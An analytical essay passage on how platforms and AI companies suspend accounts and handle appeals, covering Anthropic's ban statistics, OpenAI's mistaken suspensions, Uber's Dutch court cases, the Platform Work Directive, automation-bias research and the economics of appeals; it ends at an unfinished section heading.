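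On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta. Users who challenge a moderation decision will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files (Ströbele Romero, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, 2026). Meta has four months to make the changes. *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes the new complaint tools as meant for people whose posts Meta removes or demotes, so it isn't entirely clear how much they will help people who have lost a whole account.

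If they do apply to suspensions, they would address a weakness. A parent could attach a doctor's request for a photograph, and a hacked user could attach a warning about a strange login. But users need to know what Meta thinks they did to choose the right three files, and someone told only that they broke "a" guideline would have to guess.

Martha Dimitratou runs Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship. She has documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. She wants Meta to explain who will examine the attachments and what part automation will play. She also wants the Commission to press for clear deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. The commitments include deadlines for Meta to build the new tools, but Ströbele Romero mentions no deadline for correcting mistakes.

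The Commission told netzpolitik.org that closing this part of the case didn't mean it had found Meta fully compliant. It can open new proceedings, but in early December it had none open on Meta's content moderation or complaint procedures.

Platforms, dispute bodies, national regulators and the Commission are addressing the problem of missing evidence in a separate process. They have been discussing best practices during 2026 and were still doing so in November. The Commission has also hired consultants to study the system, including how platforms share data and whether rulings can be enforced across borders (Tar, 2026, *EU DSA dispute settlement study includes focus on platform data and enforcement*). A useful standard for suspensions would have to specify what a platform must send when there is no single offending post, and what happens if it sends nothing.

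## Anthropic: what published ban and appeal counts can show

Appeals Centre Europe saw too few files to tell how often platforms wrongly suspend people. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has all of its own files, and twice a year it publishes how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many bans it overturned. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% in the second half of 2025 to about 11% in the first half of 2026, but it is hard to tell whether that is bad news for users.

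### Reasons for a ban

An Anthropic help page lists three reasons for banning an account: repeated violations of the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may not do with Claude; breaches of the terms of service; and creating an account from a place where the company doesn't offer Claude.

Anthropic uses versions of Claude as classifiers to find violations of its Usage Policy. Each classifier looks for a particular kind of violation, and several can check a conversation in progress, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). The company also compares uploaded images with hashes of known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses a similar mix of classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and human review, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).

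A conversation may not show whether the user is doing anything wrong. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps. The studio's instructions read like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception. A classifier strict enough to catch this from the text alone would probably also flag many people writing fiction.

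Anthropic therefore also looks at how accounts behave. SecurityBrief UK describes how accounts linked to a Chinese AI lab shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Anthropic doesn't allow the use of Claude in China, and it monitors signs such as the time zone on a user's computer, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Some innocent people show these signs too. Colleagues may pay with one company card and run the same program every morning, and a traveller may come home with a laptop still set to Shanghai time.

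Anthropic's systems can require proof of identity when they detect signs that someone is reselling access or using Claude from an unsupported country. The company bans accounts that fail the check. An honest user might fail because they have no suitable document or don't want to give one to an AI company.

### How to appeal

To appeal, a banned user logs in to the banned account at claude.ai and fills in a form, and Anthropic's Safeguards team can then investigate. The form requires a login, so someone who lost the account to a hacker may be unable to reach it. The help page gives no deadline for a reply and says replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch. It also does not promise to tell users which conversation, payment or login led to the ban, so they may have to guess what to prove.

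Banned users can usually still export their data, although Anthropic may restrict this depending on the violation. Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold because of unusual activity, which affects members whose own accounts are in good standing. These members can request a review of the hold from the screen that appears when they log in.

### Four half-years of figures

Anthropic publishes its ban and appeal counts on its Transparency Hub web page. In February 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the previous half-year. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported more than ten times as many.

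| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

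The percentages are rough. Someone banned in December may appeal in January, so the appeals in a row don't all concern the bans in that row. An overturn rate should also leave out undecided appeals, but Anthropic doesn't publish the number of decisions. If a quarter of the 398,000 appeals were still undecided at the end of June, the overturn rate for the rest was 14%.

Repeat appeals could distort the figures as well. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, counts duplicates separately in its EU figures for the second half of 2025. It approved 42% of all user appeals, or 47% excluding duplicates. Anthropic doesn't say how it counts a user who appeals twice.

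### What might explain the jump

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic does not explain the jump in bans, but its stated reasons for banning people changed between editions. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy, as it had in February. The next edition, from January 2026, added violations of the consumer and commercial terms and the policy on supported regions. But in that edition Anthropic (2026) reported only 1.45 million bans, so the wider wording came half a year before the jump and can't explain it alone. It is also unclear whether the earlier counts left out bans for these other reasons or the earlier wording was incomplete.

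Stricter enforcement of the regional rules probably contributed. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) addressed Chinese companies that had continued to use Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes proxy services that create thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then sell access to people and AI labs in China. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

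The campaigns Anthropic has described are far too small to account for the 11.4 million bans, though. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them (Fortune, 2026), which is about 0.2% of the total. Anthropic also sent 15,079 child safety reports to NCMEC in the same half-year, but even if each had led to a separate ban, those bans would make up only about 0.1% of the total.

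There may have been many more fake accounts that Anthropic never traced to a lab. But the share of bans that led to an appeal hardly changed from 3.6%. If nearly all of the extra bans had hit fake accounts, and their owners had simply opened new ones, that share should have fallen sharply, to about 0.5% if the ten million extra bans led to no extra appeals. The wave of bans may have hit many real customers, or the operators of fake accounts may appeal too, which takes little effort if software fills in the forms.

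### From overturned bans to wrongful bans

If every overturn in the first half of 2026 was correct, Anthropic had wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts. The true number could be higher because this count leaves out wrongly banned users who didn't appeal or who lost their appeals.

The simplest way to estimate the total number of wrongful bans is to assume that they made up the same share of bans among people who didn't appeal as among those who did. Applying the 10.6% to all 11.4 million bans gives about 1.2 million wrongful bans in six months. The same calculation gives about 47,000 for the previous six months.

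The assumption could easily be wrong. Innocent users have more reason to appeal if they have paid for a subscription or built their work around Claude, while someone with 5,000 fake accounts may not bother to defend each one. If innocent users do appeal more often than guilty ones, 1.2 million is too high. The estimate is too low if they appeal less often, which could happen if innocent people with free accounts just switch to another chatbot and resellers who depend on access to Claude appeal every time.

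A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the share of appeals that come from wrongly banned users, *w* the share of all bans that are wrong, and *k* how many times as likely a wrongly banned user is to appeal as a rightly banned one. Then

*w* / (1 − *w*) = (1/*k*) × *q* / (1 − *q*)

Suppose for now that reviewers judge every appeal correctly, so *q* is 10.6%. If wrongly banned users are ten times as likely to appeal as rightly banned users, about 133,000 bans were wrong, or 1.2% of the total. If they are half as likely, about 2.2 million were wrong, or 19%. Anthropic publishes no data that would let readers calculate this ratio, *k*.

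Reviewers also make mistakes, so even the minimum of 42,000 may be too high. Suppose they reinstate 90% of the innocent users who appeal, but also 5% of the guilty ones. Because many more guilty users appeal, about 18,600 of the reinstatements would be mistakes, and only about 23,400 of the 42,000 overturned bans would have been wrong. A company might also deliberately overturn a correct ban to give the user a second chance.

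If reviewers are instead too strict, the number of overturned bans understates the number of wrongful ones. For example, if reviewers never reinstated a guilty user but recognised only half of the innocent users who appealed, 42,000 overturned bans would mean that another 42,000 innocent users had their appeals rejected.

### Why a low overturn rate proves little

A low overturn rate may mean that a company's bans are accurate or that its reviewers reject nearly every appeal. The table shows four hypothetical companies, each with 100,000 appeals and reviewers who never reinstate a guilty user.

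| Company | Innocent users who appeal | Share of them reinstated | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate bans, excellent review | 3,000 | 100% | 3% |
| Careless bans, poor review | 30,000 | 10% | 3% |
| Less accurate bans, excellent review | 10,500 | 100% | 10.5% |
| Careless bans, better review | 30,000 | 35% | 10.5% |

As with upheld complaints under the Digital Services Act, a rise from 3% to 10.5% could mean that bans became less accurate or that review improved, and Anthropic's figures don't show which.

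The figures also fit a third explanation, that the mix of cases changed while the bans and the reviewers stayed the same. Somebody banned over their location can often resolve the case with a document, but proving that a suspicious conversation was research for a novel is much harder. If location and identity bans made up a larger share of the total in 2026, the overturn rate would rise even if Anthropic judged each kind of case as well as before. The company could test this by publishing its bans and appeals by reason. It already publishes a similar breakdown of its child safety reports, of which 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier for new images.

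Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Tumblr approved 42% of appeals, about thirteen times Anthropic's overturn rate in the same half-year. But Tumblr's figure includes appeals about individual posts, and its reviewers may be more willing to admit mistakes, so the gap doesn't mean its moderation was thirteen times worse.

### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions

OpenAI publishes less about its bans. Its *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government data requests and for reports to NCMEC (126,597 in the first half of 2026). *Public Data. Public Sources*, a page on the anonymous campaign site No AI Lockout, notes that OpenAI has no public table of bans and appeals like Anthropic's. OpenAI's reports under the EU's Digital Services Act do cover some terminations. The report for 2024 includes ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI closed over content, but would leave out any closed over a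 payment or a suspicious login.

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI suspended some users by mistake. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a timestamped copy of the company's status updates, shows that OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC. About two hours later it announced that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". It marked the incident as resolved at 16:09, but found more affected users that evening and didn't close it until the next morning. Besides restoring access, staff had to repair subscriptions and credits. The updates don't give the cause or the number of accounts affected.

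This correction was quick compared with the other cases, and users didn't have to win individual appeals to benefit from it. But correcting suspensions in bulk can also make appeal figures misleading. If a company finds a faulty batch of suspensions and reverses them all, those mistakes may never appear among its overturned appeals, so its overturn rate could stay low in a half-year when it wrongly suspended thousands of people.

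A user banned just before the incident appealed without success, then asked for help in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*. The reply said that the ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed it manually, and it treated the appeal decision as final. The ban may well have been correct. But the incident that began on 5 June doesn't show whether it was, and a user outside the affected group can't check how OpenAI decided which suspensions were part of the incident.

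### Auditing a random sample

A company could estimate its error rate much better by checking a random sample of all its suspensions, including those that nobody appealed, because who chooses to appeal doesn't affect which cases go into the sample.

Suppose Anthropic drew 1,000 of its 11.4 million bans at random and found that 30 were wrong. The best estimate of the error rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1% to 4.3%, or between 240,000 and 480,000 wrongful bans. That range is wide, but it is far more useful than a minimum of 42,000 that depends on the reviewers being right. It would also take only 1,000 reviews, when the company already has to deal with 398,000 appeals.

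However, a single average could hide a serious problem. Suppose 11 million of the bans correctly removed mass-produced fake accounts, and the other 400,000 removed ordinary customers, a fifth of whom were innocent. The overall error rate would be only 0.7%, but 80,000 people would have wrongly lost their accounts. A sample of 1,000 bans would include about 35 ordinary customers, too few to measure their error rate well. Anthropic would do better to sample separately for each ban reason, and for paid or long-standing accounts. It could then publish the precision of each kind of ban, meaning the share that fell on actual rule-breakers.

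Anthropic could also audit a sample of rejected appeals to estimate how often its reviewers wrongly uphold bans. About 356,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 didn't get a ban overturned. If all of them were rejected, and auditors found that 10% of a sample came from innocent users, Anthropic could estimate that it had wrongly rejected roughly 36,000 appeals.

The auditors shouldn't know the software's score or whether the user had appealed, since either could sway them. They should also ask the user for an explanation, because the file may lack a crucial fact, as it did when Google's reviewers looked at the fathers' photographs. Many people won't reply, and some who do will lie, so auditors should report the cases they can't decide as a separate category. If 30 bans in a sample of 1,000 were clearly wrong and another 50 were impossible to judge, the share of wrong bans would lie between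 3% and 8%.

Privacy is the best objection to this. People would have to read conversations, some of them intimate, from users who never asked for a review. Anthropic could reduce the intrusion by starting with the passage or login that triggered the ban and reading the rest only if necessary. Reviewing bans over location or payment might not require reading any conversations.

Meta already applies the basic method to posts by having people check a sample of those it removes to calculate its precision. Applying it to accounts would be especially helpful for Anthropic's next set of figures. *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company expanded its enforcement in August and September 2026, and *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a revised Usage Policy took effect on 12 November.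 The count for the second half of 2026 will therefore combine bans under two sets of rules.

Anthropic also has a financial reason to want the answer. It told investors that customers who broke its rules had brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, before it restricted or closed their accounts. If some of those customers had not actually broken the rules, the company was turning away legitimate business.

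## Uber and Ola: what counts as human review

Anthropic's counts don't show how its staff decide appeals, and companies rarely have to prove that their reviewers do more than approve software's recommendations. Uber had to try to prove this in the Dutch courts after it permanently suspended four drivers for fraud. It said employees had made the final decision each time, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal accepted this for only one of the four.

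### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The drivers relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. In these cases, the company must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

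Most disputes are about the word "solely", which also limits the ban on automated complaint decisions in Article 20 of the Digital Services Act. If any click by an employee counted as human review, a company could avoid Article 22 by having someone approve each automated decision with a click. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidelines that require a meaningful intervention by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*).

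### The four drivers

Uber used software called ERAF, which applied dozens of rules to look for fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, reports Uber's claim that two members of its operational risk team then decided whether to suspend a driver. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. Both had to agree to a suspension, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

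In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description of its review process as showing meaningful human intervention. The Court of Appeal wanted evidence that Uber had followed that process for these drivers. Uber didn't explain how its employees had influenced the decisions about drivers 1, 2 and 4, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted them or let them respond. Their notices gave no details of the alleged fraud and said the decision was final.

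WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked in Kraków, and that the court had no examples or figures to show that the team spoke to drivers after temporarily blocking them and before deciding whether to make the block permanent. The court concluded that Uber hadn't shown that the team's work was much more than a "purely symbolic act".

Driver 3 lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him or her before the suspension, which nobody disputed. The notice had also described the behaviour that led to the suspension. An interview is reasonable evidence of human involvement, since it can give the reviewer information that the software lacked. But it doesn't establish that the decision was right, because an employee can listen to an explanation and give it no weight, as Google's support agents did with Jennifer Watkins.

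The other three drivers won because the court found fault with how Uber had made its decisions and what it had told them, not because they had proved their innocence. The court ordered Uber to give them the data behind the decisions so they could check its accuracy.

A parallel case concerned Ola, a ride-hailing company with an Indian parent. Its software had deducted money from drivers' pay, and in 2021 the District Court ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. According to WageIndicator, Ola's drivers also asked on appeal about its "fraud probability score" and the "earnings profile" it kept on each of them.

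The Court of Appeal granted most of the drivers' requests in the Uber and Ola cases. Companies had to disclose the factors behind an automated decision and their relative weight, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. Uber objected that fraudsters could use the details to get around its checks and that competitors could copy them. The court didn't dismiss this objection entirely, but it held that trade secrets couldn't justify refusing all information when Uber could have given some.

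In these rulings, the court read the right to an explanation in Article 15 as covering only fully automated decisions. If an employee plays a meaningful part in a decision, the driver loses that right as well as the protection of Article 22, even if the process was mostly automated. Metikoš criticises this reading and prefers that of Austria's data protection authority, which had granted a request for an explanation of a decision that wasn't fully automated. The court's reading gives companies a reason to add a reviewer whether or not the reviewer improves their decisions.

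The EU's Court of Justice made that move riskier in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. The court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a loan. The same reasoning might apply to a fraud score that reviewers nearly always follow, although Schufa produced the score and a separate company used it.

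### Penalties and an €825 million fine

The drivers won in April, but in October 2023 the District Court found that Uber still hadn't given two of them, from the UK and Portugal, meaningful information about their dismissals. It ordered the company to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by ADCU, the drivers' union that helped bring the case.

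A separate complaint by 171 French drivers led to a much larger penalty. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about them. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed.

This case also covered temporary suspensions. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber's software blocked drivers when it concluded, for example, that they had taken unnecessary detours to raise the fare or had accepted trips they didn't mean to complete. Both signals can have innocent explanations, such as a closed road or a passenger who never appeared. Uber replied that these blocks were usually brief and that it never made one permanent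 without human review. But drivers can't earn while blocked, and the authority treated the block itself as a decision that needed a person, so a later review wasn't enough.

The authority also found that software had permanently suspended some drivers with persistently low ratings, which Uber denies. Uber called the fine disproportionate because it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The fine would be about €6.5 million for each of those drivers, but that calculation leaves out four of the five years and every temporary block. Nobody has published the number of temporary blocks.

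The law behind the fine may change before the appeal ends. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. Under the proposal, a company could use software alone even where a person could have made the decision.

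### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive (EU 2024/2831), a newer EU law, goes further than Article 22 for people who work through apps, including the self-employed. Under its Article 10, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being". The rule doesn't include the word "solely", and workers don't have to show that the effects were significant.

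The people who oversee the software must have the competence, training and authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Platforms must also evaluate, at least every two years, how decisions made or supported by software affect workers.

Article 11 requires the platform to give written reasons for a suspension no later than the day it takes effect, and to name a contact person who can discuss the facts with the worker. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned reply. When a decision has infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it promptly, or pay compensation if it can't. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may mean changing the software or switching it off.

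These rights apply whether software made the decision or only supported it. This closes the gap in the Amsterdam rulings, because a platform can no longer avoid explaining a decision by involving an employee. Under these rights, Driver 3 would have been entitled to reasons and a review, like the other three drivers.

Requiring human review means the platform needs someone on duty to suspend the driver if a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning. That seems reasonable for a company that takes bookings all night, but it would be harder for a small one.

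Few workers can rely on any of this yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four of the 27 (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) did so in time. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, citing EUobserver, reports that about ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had already met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft law. A day before the deadline, they counted three countries that had adopted the law, not including Lithuania.

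The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company until it becomes part of national law. A driver in Berlin who loses an account this week still has to rely on Article 22, so the outcome depends on whether a court thinks Uber's reviewers did enough.

Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch also give a rough idea of how often apps suspend workers by mistake. In the organisation's survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had suspended them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared. The share cleared could be too high, because workers who never got back onto an app may have been harder to survey. Even so, that is a lot of mistaken suspensions for people who may need the next week's fares to pay their rent.

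### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

All these rules assume that a person who looks at a wrong flag will often recognise it. Suppose software wrongly flags 10,000 drivers. If reviewers reject 90% of these flags, 1,000 innocent drivers lose their accounts. If they reject only 30%, 7,000 do. In either case, the company could truthfully say that a human made every decision.

The share of flags that reviewers reject doesn't show how good they are, either. The table adds 10,000 correct flags to the example.

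| Reviewers | Wrong flags rejected | Correct flags rejected | Innocent drivers suspended | Guilty drivers suspended | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 5% | 1,000 | 9,500 | about 90% |
| Deferential | 30% | 5% | 7,000 | 9,500 | about 58% |
| Lenient to everyone | 90% | 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

The lenient reviewers spare as many innocent drivers as the careful ones, but they also let 9,000 fraudsters keep working.

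Uber's rule that two employees must agree could prevent many wrongful suspensions, but only if the second reviewer judges each case afresh. Two deferential reviewers working independently would both uphold a wrong flag 49% of the time, leaving 4,900 wrongful suspensions. If the second reviewer simply went along with the first, there would still be 7,000.

Experiments on automation bias suggest that real reviewers can resemble the deferential team. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still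 fell from 82% to about 46%. Automation bias may not explain the whole drop, since the radiologists might have misread some of those images without any suggestion.

Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from a chatbot. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, which included checking its output. Those who got sound advice throughout scored about 85% on average, and those who got advice with planted errors in three of the cases scored about 73%.

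These were doctors with a patient's scan or history in front of them, so the numbers can't be applied directly to fraud teams. A moderator may do worse, because the file often lacks the fact that would clear the user, as it did when Google's reviewer agreed with the classifier about Mark's photographs.

A more encouraging study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), looked at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania whose staff used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had made the software show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They hadn't been told about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit the case.

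### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee software used by governments. Some ban decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials need not follow its advice, and others require their involvement to be "meaningful".

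He cites evidence suggesting that people mostly can't oversee software the way these policies require, because they defer to it when it is wrong and override it when it is right. Yet he argues that the policies make faulty software seem safe to use, since a person is supposed to catch the errors. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can also blame the employee who approved it. A rule meant to protect people may therefore help an agency introduce a system it should never have used.

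Green would put the burden on the institution instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Green wrote about governments, but his worry also applies to Uber's defence. Uber pointed to its two reviewers and their protocols, and this persuaded one court, which had no evidence of how often the reviewers had disagreed with the software.

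One reply is that the hotline study shows people can catch errors under good conditions, so the law should require those conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz and colleagues, tries to specify them. An overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on them, and the right intentions. Many existing arrangements would fail this standard, but an employer could fix the problems that make them fail.

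Green could answer that a company has little incentive to fix them, because deferential reviewers are faster and cheaper. The Platform Work Directive partly addresses this by requiring trained staff with authority, regular evaluations, and changes to software that keeps infringing workers' rights. But it doesn't set a minimum share of wrong flags that reviewers must catch, or require a platform to prove, before it starts using the system, that its reviewers catch any.

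Removing the reviewers but keeping the software would leave suspended workers worse off, since even the deferential team in the example above saves 3,000 drivers. But Green isn't proposing that. He would want the company to do without a detection system so inaccurate that it needed near-perfect reviewers. This is feasible for fraud, since Uber could hold back payment for a suspicious trip and let the driver keep working until someone had checked.

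### What lets a reviewer disagree

A company that wanted careful reviewers would have to give them time. Reviewing 10,000 flags takes about 167 hours at one minute each, and about 1,667 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person, at ten minutes each. Ten minutes might be enough to look at a map and see that a road was closed. Time pressure may not make people defer to automated advice more often, though. In a 2025 study of 28 pathology experts by Rosbach and colleagues, wrong AI advice led participants to abandon some of their correct first judgements. A time limit didn't make this happen more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

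Reviewers also need context that the software didn't use, such as the driver's explanation of a suspected detour and the passenger's view of the trip. It may also help if reviewers form their own opinion before they see the software's score, so that they can compare the two.

**Authority** means that a reviewer can restore the account and have the decision take effect, which Discord's reviewers couldn't do. According to PPC Land, the Dutch data protection authority added in a 2025 draft on meaningful human intervention that reviewers must also use their power to overrule an algorithm when a case warrants it.

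Finally, there must be **no penalty for reversing the machine's decision**. The directive prohibits dismissal and discipline, but extra work can also discourage reversals. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct each error they found accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to point it out. A fraud reviewer who can uphold a flag with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it faces the same temptation, particularly if the employer counts cases closed per hour. The company could require a written reason for either choice, and mix in cases it knows are innocent to see how many its reviewers clear.

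## Reddit: an experiment on ban appeals, and the theory behind it

Even careful reviewers can correct only the wrongful bans they see, and they usually see one only if the user appeals. Making appeals easier leads more innocent people to appeal, but also more guilty ones who hope for a lenient reviewer. Law-and-economics scholars have studied this trade-off in courts, and in 2022 researchers tested it on Reddit, a site made up of forums moderated by volunteers.

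### Shavell's theory of appeals

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, gave a reason for a legal system that wants fewer mistakes to spend money on an appeals court instead of better trials. Better trials cost more in every case, but an appeals court hears only the cases that losers bring. If losers usually know when the trial court was wrong, and appeal mostly in those cases, the appeals court can correct many mistakes while hearing few cases.

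For this to work, reviewers must be more likely to reverse a wrong decision than a right one, and the cost of appealing has to fall in the right range. Let *v* be what an account is worth to its owner and *c* what an appeal costs in time and trouble. Let *s* be the chance that an appeal succeeds if the ban was wrong, and *r* the chance that it succeeds if the ban was right. Wrongly banned users will appeal and rightly banned ones won't if

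*rv* < *c* < *sv*

Suppose an account is worth $100, and reviewers restore the accounts of 90% of innocent users and 10% of guilty ones who appeal. An appeal is then worth $90 to an innocent user and $10 to a guilty one. If appealing takes an hour, and both users value that hour at $30, only the innocent user will appeal.

Online, appeals separate innocent users from guilty ones much less cleanly. An innocent user who values the account at $20 won't spend an hour on an appeal, while a guilty reseller who stands to make $1,000 will. Innocent users also may not know what the company thinks they did, so they can't easily judge their chances.

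Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, objected that the separation might not last. If only wronged people appealed, a sensible judge would realise this and reverse every decision, and then guilty people would start appealing too. Shavell had proposed rules requiring judges to ignore the fact that somebody had appealed. Schwartz doubted that a rational judge would comply, but Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, was not persuaded. Platform reviewers are probably tempted to do the opposite. If they believe that nearly everyone who appeals is guilty, they may reject appeals without reading them properly.

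Appeals might also prevent mistakes. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argued that the threat of an appeal leads adjudicators to make better decisions, so appeals can help even if few people use them. The threat has no effect on a classifier, so it has to affect the people who choose the classifier's threshold. It worked in Fiala and Husovec's laboratory game, where losing a dispute cost the platform money. The threat is much weaker when a company reviews its own bans and a reversal costs it almost nothing.

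### What an easier appeal costs

Suppose a platform bans 1,000 accounts, 100 of them by mistake, and its reviewers judge innocent and guilty users correctly 90% of the time. At first, 60 of the wrongly banned users and 90 of the rightly banned ones appeal. The platform then makes it easier to appeal, and those numbers rise to 80 and 450. The last column shows what would happen if reviewers checked every ban without waiting for an appeal.

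| | Harder appeal | Easier appeal | Review of every ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent users reviewed | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Guilty users reviewed | 90 | 450 | 900 |
| Total reviews | 150 | 530 | 1,000 |
| Innocent users restored | 54 | 72 | 90 |
| Guilty users restored | 9 | 45 | 90 |
| Innocent users still banned | 46 | 28 | 10 |

The easier appeal restores 18 more innocent users, but it takes 380 more reviews and lets 36 more guilty users back in. That is about 21 reviews and two guilty users for each extra innocent one. If *W* is the harm of leaving an innocent user banned, *M* the harm of restoring a guilty one and *c* now the cost of a review, the change is worthwhile when

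*W* > 2*M* + 21*c*

Whether the easier appeal is a good idea depends on the offence, as does the right threshold for flags. It seems a good idea for spam if reviews are cheap, but a bad one for accounts used to groom children.

The easier appeal also lowers the overturn rate from 42% to 22%, which looks worse to anyone who wants a high rate, even though more innocent people get their accounts back. It may affect the reviewers too. Because 85% of the people who use the easier appeal are guilty, a reviewer who rejected every appeal unread would be right 85% of the time. A careful reviewer would be right 90% of the time, so a manager who looked only at overall accuracy would barely notice the difference.

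The 90% figure is probably too high. *User Appeals*, from the trust and safety workers' professional association (TSPA), explains that some companies design the appeal to repeat the original review with little or no extra information. This makes decisions more consistent, but also makes the second reviewer more likely to repeat the first one's mistake. If reviewers recognised only 30% of wrongful bans, the harder appeal would restore 18 innocent users and the easier one 24. The platform would do far better to keep the harder appeal and improve the review, since recognising 90% of them would restore 54 innocent users from the same 150 reviews.

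With the harder appeal, 40 of the 46 innocent users who stay banned never appealed. They may not be a random group. *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation* (Keller, 2022) notes that appeals tend to come from more privileged people, such as men. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025), based on interviews with people who had lost their accounts, found that transgender users and sex workers in particular faced significant barriers to recovering them through the platforms' appeals. An extra step that takes most people five minutes might be enough to make someone who faces such barriers give up.

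### The AppealMod experiment

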